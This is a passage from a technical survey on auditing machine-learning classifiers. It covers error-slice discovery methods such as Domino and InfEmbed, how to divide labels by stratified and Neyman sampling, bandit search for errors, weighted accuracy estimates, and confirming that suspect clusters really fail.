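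A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the answer changes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this for concept bottleneck models, which estimate whether an input has certain named features, or concepts, and then compute the answer from those estimates alone. A model for skin lesions might estimate "asymmetry" and "dark skin" before it answers "melanoma". CB-SLICE switches each concept on and off for the inputs the model got wrong. It keeps the concepts that shift the answer most and clusters the errors by the model's estimates of those concepts. It then names the concepts that, if switched, would do most to move errors out of their cluster.

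The resulting explanation comes from the audited model's calculation, whereas a caption written by another model can only describe what the pictures have in common. But few deployed models have a concept bottleneck. The method also requires the correct value of every concept for each input it clusters, which adds to the labelling work.

### Searching for groups that are similar and error-prone

Methods that include inputs the model got right, as well as its errors, can compare error rates between groups. The simplest method sorts labelled inputs by their correct answer and the model's answer, so missed cases form one group and false alarms another. Domino (Eyuboglu et al.) also requires the inputs in a group to resemble one another.

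Domino represents each input with CLIP or a similar network and fits a Gaussian mixture with two additions. Besides a centre and a width, each group has a set of probabilities for the correct answer and another for the model's answer. With zᵢ as the representation of input i, yᵢ as its correct answer and ŷᵢ as the model's answer, Domino looks for the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | group j) × P(yᵢ | group j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | group j)^γ

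The version that Bissoto and colleagues used on skin lesions drops the third factor. In both versions, γ sets how much weight the model's answers get. Suppose an input's representation fits group 1 a hundred times better than group 2, but the model's answer for it has a probability of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2. If everything else is equal and γ is 1, the input clearly belongs to group 1. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. The answer then favours group 2 by (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357 to 1, which outweighs the 100 to 1 in favour of group 1 from the representation. A large γ therefore helps to collect errors, but it may group unlike inputs.

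Fitting starts from groups in which almost all members share the same pairing of correct answer and model's answer. It produces 25 groups, and Domino reports those in which the two sets of probabilities differ most. This ranking fails to identify a group that is half missed cases and half false alarms. In such a group, each answer is as common among the correct answers as among the model's answers, so the difference is zero even though every prediction is wrong. Domino relies on γ to keep the two kinds of error in separate groups.

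The 1,235 test cases described earlier contain three kinds of planted failure. In some, the researchers made a subclass rare in the training data, at 1–10% of its class. In others, they introduced a shortcut or corrupted the labels of one subclass. Domino found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Rare groups were the hardest to find, which is discouraging for an auditor interested in unfamiliar inputs. On groups caused by a shortcut, the simple sorting by answers did better than Domino. This makes sense, because a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will miss the collapsed lungs without drains and raise false alarms on healthy lungs with them. Each of these two kinds of error already matches a single pairing of correct answer and model answer.

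These tests count only the ten highest-ranked inputs, so a method can succeed without finding most of a group's members. But a trained model may also have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit.

### Errors with the same source in the training data

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, set a stricter requirement than resemblance, namely that the errors in a group should be "wrong for the same reason". They define the reason through the training data. The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is the estimated change in the model's loss on z, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, if developers removed z′ and retrained the model:

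I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L lists how the loss on an example changes with each model parameter, and H describes how the average loss curves around the parameters' current values. Two test examples have the same reason if every training example influences them similarly. Comparing these influences directly would require one number per training example for each test example, so the method, InfEmbed, compresses each test example into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers, that approximately preserves the influences. It then clusters the embeddings with k-means.

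The calculation is easier to follow for the last layer of a network alone. The similarity of two examples is then

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

where x is an example's representation, y is its correct answer written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and p is the model's probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives 90% to the wrong one, so y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For two errors of this kind, the first factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If the second example has the same label but the model gave it 90%, its y − p is (0.1, −0.1), and the factor falls to 0.18. Two inputs with nearly identical representations can therefore end up in different clusters because the model got one right and the other wrong.

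InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most hurt the model's performance on a group. In one group from a classifier of everyday images, the most common correct labels were vine snake and analogue clock. The most harmful training images all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In another test, the researchers added a mark to every training X-ray from one age group. About 80% of the training examples that contributed most to the resulting errors had the mark.

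InfEmbed was more accurate than Domino on the planted groups for eight of the nine combinations of data type and kind of failure. On a second, artificial benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best earlier method, but its false discovery rate was also higher (15% compared with 7%). InfEmbed also needs the training data and the model's parameters, while Domino needs only the model's answers.

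InfEmbed grouped 7,600 news stories, 475 of which a classifier had got wrong. Nine of the groups, with 452 stories in total, had an accuracy of 3%, so they contained about 92% of all the errors. This concentration is less impressive than it looks, because InfEmbed used the correct answers, and therefore the errors, to form the groups.

One of the nine groups consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier had classified as "world", and the examples shown named places such as Britain and Nigeria. The classifier may well have been right about many other business stories that name a country, which would probably have been put in a different group. To learn its error rate on all business stories that name a country, the auditor would need a confirmation set. Another group, of 139 stories, seems to have contained labelling mistakes, since stories about Intel's profits were labelled science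 and technology and the classifier had answered "business".

Alblas and colleagues form the groups without using the errors. They subtract the average representation of each image's class from the image's own representation, so that the clusters reflect the surroundings more than the object. They then cluster all the test images, have a language model describe each cluster, and only afterwards calculate the classifier's accuracy on each one. The method left 53% of undamaged dog photographs unclustered.

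The worst of the nine clusters had 14 cluttered, blurry images. The classifier got four of them wrong, an accuracy of 71% compared with 90% overall. One or two errors would be normal, and about 4% of clusters of that size would have at least four by chance. Because this was the worst of nine clusters, the result is weak evidence of a real failure.

### Finding one dense group at a time

Domino and InfEmbed divide all labelled inputs into groups and then look for groups where the model performs badly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for the single group that best combines high loss with close resemblance among its members. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in representation space and define a group's compactness as the average number of links per member that stay inside the group. Because this measure counts links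 between neighbours, a group strung out along a curve can still be compact.

Every input i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. If lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 when j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, the method maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

subject to a limit on the total weight, which the auditor sets as a fraction of the data. The inputs with the highest weights form the group. To find another, the auditor removes this group and runs the search again.

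The constant λ sets the trade-off between including more errors and forming a more compact group. Suppose a group can contain at most three inputs, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Three unconnected errors score 3. Two errors and a correct prediction that are all neighbours of one another have six links, counting both directions, and score 2 + 6λ. The connected group scores higher if λ is more than 1/6.

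The method uses only the loss, so it also works for models that locate objects or predict numbers, which Domino cannot handle. On the planted groups, 61% of its ten highest-ranked inputs were correct for rare groups and 47% for shortcuts, compared with 53% and 36% for Domino in the same study. Yu and colleagues did not test InfEmbed, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is better. Their search always returns a group of roughly the requested size, even if the model's errors are scattered at random.

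### Failures missing from the labelled data

All these methods can find a failure only if the labelled data contain examples of it. Wang and colleagues call this a major limitation of their approach. Attaoui and colleagues designed SAFE with the same limitation. When it selects new images for retraining, it leaves out those that are far from every known cluster of errors. They assume that the test data represent real use, which is false by definition for unfamiliar inputs.

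Suppose the auditor in the running example has 10,000 labelled test examples from the developers, none of which resemble cluster C. Any of the methods will return groups of errors, some perhaps serious, but none of these groups will involve C. To collect 20 of the model's errors in C, the auditor would need to label about 6,700 random deployment inputs, or about 33 inputs from C if clustering without labels had already isolated it.

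An auditor looking for failures on unfamiliar inputs should therefore cluster without labels first. Clustering with known errors makes sense when labels are plentiful and come from the same population as the deployment data. This happens when true outcomes become known without manual labelling, or when the developers have a large, recent test set. Known errors are also useful for studying familiar inputs, which an unfamiliarity score mostly doesn't flag. Even then, Eyuboglu and colleagues advise testing the model on a representative labelled sample as well, because a tool that misses some failures can give false reassurance.

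After a first round of labelling, the auditor can use the known errors to refine the clusters. With 12 clusters and 33 labels in each, there would be about 40 errors, half of them from C. That is too few to fit Domino's 25 groups, and the auditor would probably learn more by reading all 40. Once later rounds bring the total to several hundred, methods like Domino can help split a cluster that contains two problems or connect clusters that share one.

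The auditor then has to find more members of the group among unlabeled inputs. They can search for "stories that mention both a company and a country", or for inputs whose CLIP representations are close to the group's average. They can't search for "business stories that the model calls world news", because they would first need to know which stories are about business.

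## Dividing a limited number of labels among clusters

The best way for an auditor to divide labels among clusters depends on what the labels are for. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor should give most labels to the familiar inputs, because these make up most of the data. Measuring each cluster's error rate separately takes about as many labels for a small cluster as for a large one. To find as many errors as possible, perhaps to study them, the auditor should put nearly all the labels in the clusters where the model fails most often.

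The table compares five ways of dividing 400 labels in the running example, where the error rate is 2% for familiar inputs, 4% for cluster A, 10% for B and 60% for C. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and the margin of error is about twice that. The last column gives the number of errors the auditor can expect to find.

| Division | Familiar | A | B | C | Standard error, overall rate | Margin of error, C | Errors found |
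|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (on average) | 380 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.78 points | too few labels | 10 |
| Proportional | 380 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 points | too few labels | 10 |
| Neyman | 365 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 0.73 points | ±36 points | 13 |
| Compromise | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.85 points | ±14 points | 42 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.33 points | ±10 points | 76 |

### Estimating the overall error rate

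In stratified sampling, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each group, measures the error rate r̂ₖ in each sample, and combines the results using the known share of inputs in each group:

R̂ = Σ wₖ r̂ₖ

This estimate is unbiased however the auditor divides the labels, as long as every group gets some. The division affects only its variance, which is the square of the standard error. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, give the variance for any division:

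Var(R̂) = Σ wₖ² σₖ² / nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of labels in group k, and σₖ² = rₖ(1 − rₖ) measures how mixed the model's results are in that group. It is zero if the model gets everything in the group right or everything wrong, and highest at an error rate of 50%.

With n labels in total, the three standard methods have these variances:

- Random sampling ignores the groups: R(1 − R) / n
- Proportional sampling sets nₖ = n wₖ: (1/n) Σ wₖσₖ²
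- Neyman sampling sets nₖ in proportion to wₖσₖ: (1/n) (Σ wₖσₖ)²

Neyman sampling gives the lowest variance for a given set of groups. All three formulas omit a small correction that applies when the auditor labels a large part of a group.

In the example, the standard error for random sampling is 0.78 percentage points, which was rounded to 0.8 earlier. For proportional sampling, the sum is

0.95 × 0.0196 + 0.03 × 0.0384 + 0.015 × 0.09 + 0.005 × 0.24 = 0.0223

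and dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives 0.75 points. For Neyman sampling, the sum of the wₖσₖ is 0.133 + 0.0059 + 0.0045 + 0.0024 = 0.146, and dividing by √400 gives 0.73 points.

These gains are small. An auditor sampling at random would need about 453 labels to match the Neyman result with 400. Proportional sampling removes only the variance from differences between clusters, which here is 7% of the total. Cluster C differs greatly from the rest, but it holds just 0.5% of the inputs. Neyman sampling gives C more than three times its proportionate share, but that is still only about seven labels.

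Equal division does much worse at this task. It leaves only 100 of the 400 labels for the familiar inputs, which carry 95% of the weight, so its estimate of the overall rate is about as good as one from 136 random labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which groups a model's outputs by confidence before auditing them, warns that equal division can oversample small groups and neglect those that hold most of the outputs. This is a problem for estimating overall accuracy, but an auditor who wants to know about the small groups has good reason to oversample them.

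### Choosing the division before the error rates are known

Neyman sampling requires each group's σₖ, which depends on the error rate the auditor is trying to measure. Yu, Zhai and Sra propose two ways around this. In the simpler one, the auditor spends a small part of the budget equally across the groups and uses the results to estimate each σₖ². Each further label then goes to the group where it is expected to reduce the variance most, which is the group with the highest value of

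wₖ² σ̂ₖ² / (nₖ(nₖ + 1))

The method can go badly wrong when errors are rare. Suppose the auditor in the example first labels 10 inputs from each group. There is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that the model makes no errors on the 10 familiar inputs. The estimated σ² for familiar inputs is then zero, so the method assigns them no more labels, and their estimated error rate stays at zero. Even if the auditor measured the error rates of A, B and C perfectly, the overall estimate would be 0.57% instead of 2.47%. Yu, Zhai and Sra prove that the variance approaches the Neyman minimum as the number of labels grows, but 400 labels can be too few for that guarantee to help.

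Their other method starts with two labels in each group and adds to each estimated σₖ² an allowance that shrinks as the group gets more labels. A large group that has shown no errors therefore keeps getting labels. An auditor could get similar protection by giving every group at least its proportionate share of, say, half the budget.

Better divisions also bring limited gains in practice. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores to predict which groups of outputs will vary most in human ratings, and gives those groups more labels. On one collection of preference judgements, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by 3% with one scoring model and 7% with another. In the running example, Neyman sampling reduces it by 5% compared with proportional sampling if the auditor knows the true error rates.

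### Grouping by predicted correctness

An auditor who cares only about the overall rate can gain more by changing the groups. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of forming them. One applies k-means to the representations of the images, as in the clustering described earlier. The other predicts the probability that the model is right on each image, then applies k-means to those probabilities alone.

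Grouping by predicted correctness generally gave more precise estimates because the variance depends on each group's size and error rate, not its content. If the model is wrong on 5% of car interiors and 5% of mountain lakes, separating them doesn't make the overall estimate more precise. Separating easy mountain lakes from hard ones does, even if their representations are close together.

The audited model in these tests was a version of CLIP, which classified images for a wide range of tasks. The simplest predictor of whether an answer was correct was the model's own confidence. A better predictor was the probability that a larger version of CLIP gave to the smaller model's answer. Every test used ten groups. Compared with random sampling, proportional sampling needed just as many labels on one dataset, about a fifth as many on a collection of car photographs, and about a tenth as many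 on a standard set of small pictures, the largest gain.

Unlike proportional sampling, Neyman sampling was sometimes less precise than random sampling. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images with the highest predicted correctness, where the model made more errors than the predictions implied. The problem disappeared when the researchers used the larger model's predictions and calibrated them, adjusting them so that, for instance, the model is right on about 90% of images with a prediction of 90%. The calibration used the correct answers for half of each dataset, far more labels than an auditor would normally have.

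Predictions of correctness can also improve an estimate from a random sample that someone has already labelled. The auditor averages the predictions over all the deployment data, then adds the average difference between actual and predicted correctness in the sample. If the predictions average 96% and the model is right 1.5 points less often than predicted in the sample, the estimate is 94.5%. With calibrated predictions, this estimate was about as precise as one from stratified sampling with proportional division.

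Fogliato and colleagues advise caution with data unlike the training data, because predicted correctness may then be a poor guide to where the model is right. The gains may shrink, and Neyman sampling may do considerably worse than proportional sampling. Grouping images by predicted correctness can also hide failure groups from an auditor. If a model confidently calls white dogs cats, those images will have high predicted correctness and be grouped with the apparently reliable ones. The overall estimate stays unbiased, but the auditor doesn't discover that the model fails on white dogs. An auditor who wants both a good overall estimate and the failure groups needs to keep the clusters based on content, perhaps splitting the familiar inputs further by predicted correctness.

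### Measuring each cluster

The precision of a cluster's own error rate depends on the number of labels in it and hardly at all on the cluster's size. The margin of error is about

2 √(rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ)

With 100 labels from each cluster, the auditor can estimate C's 60% error rate to within about 10 points, B's 10% to within 6 and A's 4% to within 4. Neyman sampling is the best way to divide the labels for estimating the overall error rate, but it would give C only seven labels, and the estimate of C's error rate would then range from about 24% to 96%.

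The compromise in the table gives 50 labels to each of the three clusters and 250 to the familiar inputs. With this division, the rate for C can be estimated to within 14 points, and the standard error of the overall rate is 0.85 points, compared with 0.75 under proportional sampling. The increase is small because nearly all the uncertainty about the overall rate comes from the familiar inputs, so its precision depends mainly on how many labels they get. An auditor with a few small clusters can usually divide labels this way without losing much precision in the overall rate.

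Measuring a model's accuracy on each of 20 clusters to within 10 percentage points could require 2,000 labels, so an auditor with only 400 has to accept wider margins, merge some clusters or choose which ones to measure. The auditor could reasonably start by labeling a few inputs in each cluster, then label more only where the early results are bad or errors would be especially harmful.

Some clusters will show no errors. The formula above would then give a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved that the model is never wrong there. The rule of three is more sensible, putting the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n labels with no errors. This bound is the error rate r at which n correct answers in a row would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n when n is larger than about 30.

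The upper bound is therefore about 5% after 60 labels with no errors, and about 9% after 33. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age range, with n being the number of patients in the subgroup. Likewise, 400 labels without an error across all the data would provide very little information about C, because probably only two of them came from C.

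To clear a cluster by showing that its error rate is below 4%, twice the rate on familiar inputs, an auditor needs 75 labels without an error. Even a cluster with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only 22% of the time (0.98^75). An auditor with few labels can identify a cluster like C quite easily but usually can't prove that another cluster is as safe as the familiar inputs.

### Searching for errors with a bandit algorithm

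If the auditor already knew about C and wanted only to find errors, 400 labels there would reveal about 240. But the auditor has to use labels to find out which clusters contain errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have hardly been tried. Here, each cluster is a machine and each label is a play.

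The payoff from a label is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus a fraction of the labelling cost. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Label one random input from each group.
2. For each group, add its average payoff so far to an allowance for uncertainty.
3. Label a random input from the group with the highest total.
4. Remove that input from the group, update the figures and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

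The allowance for group k is

√(2 ln N / Nₖ)

where Nₖ is the number of labels spent on the group and N is the number spent on all groups. It is large for a group with few labels, so the algorithm does not give up on a group after one or two correct answers. Suppose one group has produced 8 errors from 20 labels and another has produced 1 from 5. Ignoring labelling costs, their averages are 0.40 and 0.20, and their allowances are 0.57 and 1.13. The totals are 0.97 and 1.33, so the next label goes to the group with the lower error rate so far. If that group kept producing one error in five, the algorithm would return to the better group after about a dozen labels.

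Lakkaraju and colleagues make one change to the standard method, which is to give older results less weight as a group of inputs shrinks. A slot machine's odds stay the same, but the share of errors among a group's remaining inputs changes as the group is used up. A result's weight is the number of unlabelled inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. If 80 were left then and 40 are left now, the result counts half. Nₖ and N are sums of these weights.

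The researchers tested the method on four datasets, with a budget of 20% of the inputs that the model had confidently assigned to one chosen class. They measured regret, which is the gap between a method's total payoff and the expected payoff of always sampling from the best group. Given the same groups, their algorithm had the lowest regret of the bandit methods on three datasets. On the fourth, the product reviews, a standard method that discounts old results at a fixed rate did slightly better, though its performance depended on choosing the right rate.

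On the pictures of cats and dogs, the algorithm took few inputs from the group of white cats, where errors were rare. It took inputs from the group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and then continued with brown dogs. The complete method, including the grouping, also did better than labelling random inputs, the least confident predictions, or the inputs furthest from the training data. The comparison with low confidence was not very demanding, because the search covered only predictions with a confidence above 65%. The comparison with distance matters more here. The bandit algorithm found more errors without using the training data, which is evidence that an auditor should not simply label the most unfamiliar inputs first.

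Few audits can follow this procedure exactly, because it needs each label before it chooses the next input, and auditors often send inputs to annotators in a single batch, as Fogliato and colleagues and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out. Two batches can provide much of the benefit. In the earlier example, the flagged inputs form 12 equal clusters, one of which consists almost entirely of inputs from C. If the auditor labels 10 inputs in each cluster, about 6 of the 10 from that one will be errors, and no other cluster is likely to have nearly as many. Using the remaining 280 labels there brings the expected total to about 180 errors, compared with about 40 when every cluster gets 33 labels.

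However, almost all of these 180 errors would be examples of the same failure, and the auditor would probably learn little from each new one after the first 30 or so. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest an extension in which an error is worth less once the search has found enough of its kind. An auditor working in batches can do the same by setting a maximum for each cluster and moving on to the next worst cluster when it is reached.

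### Asking whether an input belongs to a group

Sometimes the auditor has noticed a pattern among the errors and wants to find more inputs that fit it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) assume that the inputs already have correct answers and spend the budget asking an annotator only whether a given input fits the pattern. This can be much easier than the original task, as with spotting metal plates on X-rays.

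The method trains a small classifier to recognise members of the group from their representations. It then asks the annotator about the input the classifier is least certain of, adds the answer to the training examples and repeats the process. The researchers tested it on online comments collected for research on toxic language, using representations from Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta.

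For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 membership answers, 2% of the 12,504 available. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than choosing a random or varied selection. A simpler classifier reached 81.0% with 3,500 answers using the raw representation, and 83.0% with 1,000 answers using one from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a representation as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

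Some groups were much easier to recognise than others. A few hundred answers were enough for comments about women or Christians, probably because such comments share many words. Comments that readers had marked "disagree" or "sad" have no such shared vocabulary, and in several tests their classifiers hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers.

These results show that an annotator can help trace an already defined group with little effort. They are weaker evidence about discovering failures, because the groups came from the dataset's categories and not from errors the researchers had noticed. Accuracy can also overstate a classifier's performance when a group is rare, because always answering "no" would then usually be right.

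### A sample full of errors misstates accuracy

Labels that have uncovered many errors can be misleading if an auditor also uses them to report the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured how misleading this can be in their 2026 comparison of 15 selection methods. They gave each method 50, 100, 150 or 200 labels and compared the model's accuracy on the selected inputs with its accuracy on the whole test set.

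The method that picked the inputs with the highest distance-based surprise found the most errors on classification tasks, an average of 105 compared with about 16 for random sampling. But its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with 1.97 for random sampling. On one collection of Android apps, the model misclassified every input the method selected. Treating that sample as representative would have put the model's accuracy at 0%, when it was actually 96%.

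The number of errors a method finds is also a poor guide to how many kinds it finds. On ordinary film reviews, surprise-based selection found about 120 errors per sample, but these fell into about two clusters. A method that combined uncertain familiar inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found about 33 errors in seven clusters. Such clusters are only a rough measure of distinct faults, but an auditor who wants variety would probably prefer the second method.

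Selection based on surprise may not always find the most errors, either. In an earlier study of five image classifiers, *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021), selection based on low confidence found more errors every time. On one network, it found an average of 85 errors from 200 labels, compared with 17 for selection based on surprise. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one favoured surprising inputs but did not always select the most surprising.

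### Correcting the estimate with weights

A sample chosen to contain errors can still give an unbiased estimate if the auditor knows how likely each input was to be selected. Suppose the auditor makes n independent draws from N inputs, and each draw selects input i with probability πᵢ. With zᵢ equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the estimate that Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) give in *DeepSample* is

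R̂ = (1 / nN) Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

The formula gives less weight to errors on inputs that were more likely to be selected, because the sample contains too many inputs like them. If every input has the same probability, 1/N, the formula reduces to the ordinary fraction of errors.

Suppose the auditor in the running example makes each unfamiliar input ten times as likely to be drawn as each familiar one. The probabilities are then 10/145,000 and 1/145,000, since 95,000 + 10 × 5,000 = 145,000. In 400 draws, the auditor can expect about 262 familiar inputs, with 5.2 errors, and 138 unfamiliar ones, with 15.7 errors. The unweighted error rate is 21/400, or 5.2%, more than twice the true rate. In the weighted estimate, each familiar error counts as 1.45 and each unfamiliar one as 0.145:

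(5.2 × 1.45 + 15.7 × 0.145) / 400 ≈ 2.47%

The standard error is 0.83 points, barely worse than the 0.78 for random sampling, and the auditor has found twice as many errors.

If each unfamiliar input were 100 times as likely to be drawn as a familiar one, the auditor would find about 40 errors, but the standard error would rise to 1.7 points. Only about 64 of the 400 draws would be familiar inputs, and each error among them would count as almost six errors, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate considerably.

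Weighting cannot correct a sample in which some inputs had no chance of being selected. If an auditor labels only the 400 most surprising inputs, all the others have a selection probability of zero, and no weight can make up for their absence. The auditor has to choose the probabilities before drawing the sample and record them. *Active Testing* (2021), which also selects informative test inputs and corrects the result with weights, warns that selection bias does far more harm in testing than in training.

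DeepEST, the method from the 2021 study by Guerriero and colleagues, is designed both to find errors and to estimate accuracy. It draws the first input at random. Each later draw has an 80% chance of favouring inputs that a score such as low confidence or high surprise marks as likely errors, and a 20% chance of being random. The random draws keep every input's probability of selection above zero. DeepEST calculates the exact probability of each draw and uses it to weight the accuracy estimate.

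With 200 labels, the version based on confidence found an average of 45 of the 95 errors that one digit-recognition network made on 10,000 images, while random sampling found about two. But its accuracy estimates were less precise than those from random sampling for all five networks, with a mean squared error about seven times as high in the worst case. A version that combined confidence with surprise found 12 errors on the same network, and its estimates were more precise than those from random sampling for three of the five networks.

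In their later comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that DeepEST misjudges accuracy by almost 23 points on classification tasks, and list it among the methods designed for estimation that do worse than random sampling. But they seem to have calculated that figure without the weights. On one set of handwritten digits, DeepEST's samples contained an average of 38 errors in 125 labels, or 30%, while the model's true error rate was 5%. The 25-point difference is almost exactly the estimation error they report for DeepEST there. The result therefore shows what happens when someone ignores the weights, but is little evidence of how well DeepEST works when used as intended.

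### Combining groups and weights

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratified sampling with weighting in a January 2026 method for monitoring deployed models. The auditor divides the labels among the groups in proportion to size. Within each group, inputs that seem likely to be errors have a higher chance of selection, and the auditor weights the results to correct for this:

R̂ = Σₖ wₖ × (1/nₖ) Σᵢ zᵢ pₖ / qᵢ

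Here pₖ is the probability of selecting any particular input in a uniform draw from group k, and qᵢ is the probability actually used for input i. The grouping fixes how many labels each group gets, so the labels cannot all go to one part of the data even if the score is unhelpful. The weights make rare errors easier to find within each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro choose proportional division because they consider Neyman sampling generally impractical for monitoring, where estimating each group's variance would take many labels.

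They tested the method on six datasets. The table shows its efficiency relative to random sampling in five cases. A value of 2 means half the mean squared error, so random sampling would need about twice as many labels to do as well.

| Dataset | Labels | Weighting only | Groups and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit defaults | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | lower than 8.97 | 8.97 |
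| Handwritten digits (Digits) | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR10) | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

On the breast cancer records, weighting alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the score predicted the errors poorly, but adding groups more than offset this. On the credit data, groups without weighting had an efficiency of 1.11, so combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. On the smaller set of digits, the groups made the estimate worse. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats grouping alone only if weighting reduces the average variance within groups, which it can fail to do when the score is badly wrong about where the errors are.

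The auditor also has to choose how strongly the score affects selection. Each input's selection probability is proportional to its score raised to a power α, so a higher α concentrates the labels on the most suspicious inputs. The researchers could try several values because they had all the correct answers, but an auditor has to choose one before seeing any labels. This choice is riskier with unfamiliar inputs because a model may be confidently wrong about them. If it is, a high α makes those errors unlikely to be selected and gives very large weights to any that are.

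A cautious auditor can choose a low α, or draw two separate samples to avoid weighting. In the example, labeling 200 randomly chosen inputs would estimate the overall error rate with a standard error of 1.1 points. The other 200 labels could go to suspicious clusters and wouldn't need to represent the rest of the data.

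## Confirming that a cluster fails and deciding what follows

Once the labels come back, some clusters will show many more errors than others, partly by chance. Suppose an auditor labels 20 inputs from each of 50 clusters, and the model's true error rate is 5% in every cluster. Each sample will contain one error on average, and any given cluster has only a 1.6% chance of showing four or more. But the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%.

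| Errors in 20 labels | Chance for one particular cluster | Chance for at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 55% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 12% |
| 6 or more | 0.03% | 2% |

The worst of the 50 clusters will have 3.7 errors on average, an apparent error rate of 18%. If the auditor labelled another 20 inputs from it, they would expect one error. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It arises because the auditor picked the cluster for its many errors, and some of those were probably due to chance, even if the cluster also has a real problem.

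Small samples make the problem worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst group, are too large on average. For the variance, they give the size of the excess:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example, the sampling variance is 0.05 × 0.95 / 20, or about 0.0024, so the measured error rates will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points even though the true rates are identical. As a quick check before looking at individual clusters, an auditor can compare the observed variance with this sampling variance. A single cluster with an error rate of 60% would more than triple the observed variance, but one at 15% would hardly change it, so the check can miss milder failures.

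### Fresh labels from the suspect cluster

The simplest remedy is to label a confirmation set, drawn at random from the cluster after the auditor has fixed its boundaries and the error rate that will count as failure. The auditor calculates the reported error rate from these new labels alone. If the auditor redraws the boundaries after seeing the labels, the new cluster needs another confirmation set.

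*Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) tests the value of separate data in simulated medical trials. Methods that searched 1,000 patients for a subgroup and measured the treatment's effect on another 500 produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect at least 95% of the time. Methods that used the same patients for both steps did poorly unless they pulled extreme estimates towards the average. However, separating the data leaves fewer patients for measuring the effect.

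Pulling estimates towards the average is useful when no more labels are available. If an auditor gives the average error rate of 5% the weight of 40 labels, which adds two errors, a cluster with four errors in 20 gets an estimate of (4 + 2)/(20 + 40), or 10%, instead of 20%. The result depends on the chosen weight, and the Bayesian methods in the simulations worked well only if their assumptions were about right. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) offers another correction, which repeats the selection on many perturbed versions of the data, measures how much chance inflates the winning subgroup's estimate on average, and subtracts that amount.

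Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much an apparent difference can shrink when it is checked on separate data. They split a language model's answers into two halves, looked for question types with unusual error rates in one half, and checked them in the other. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 candidate properties seemed to change the error rate by at least ten percentage points. The strongest candidate, questions whose documents mentioned many named things, had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first half and 5 points lower in the second. Even a real difference shrank in an artificial test with a deliberately hard type of question, where the gap fell from 67 points to 48.

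A model can perform poorly on a cluster even if the test fails to confirm it. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. For an 80% chance of confirmation, the gap had to be about 36 points with the larger samples and 46 with the smallest. Cluster B in the running example, which has a 10% error rate, would also often go unconfirmed. Suppose the auditor collects 50 fresh labels and wants evidence that the rate exceeds 5%, about twice the overall rate. That takes at least six errors, which B will produce only 38% of the time. Cluster C, which has a 60% error rate, will be confirmed almost every time.

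### Correcting for the number of clusters tested

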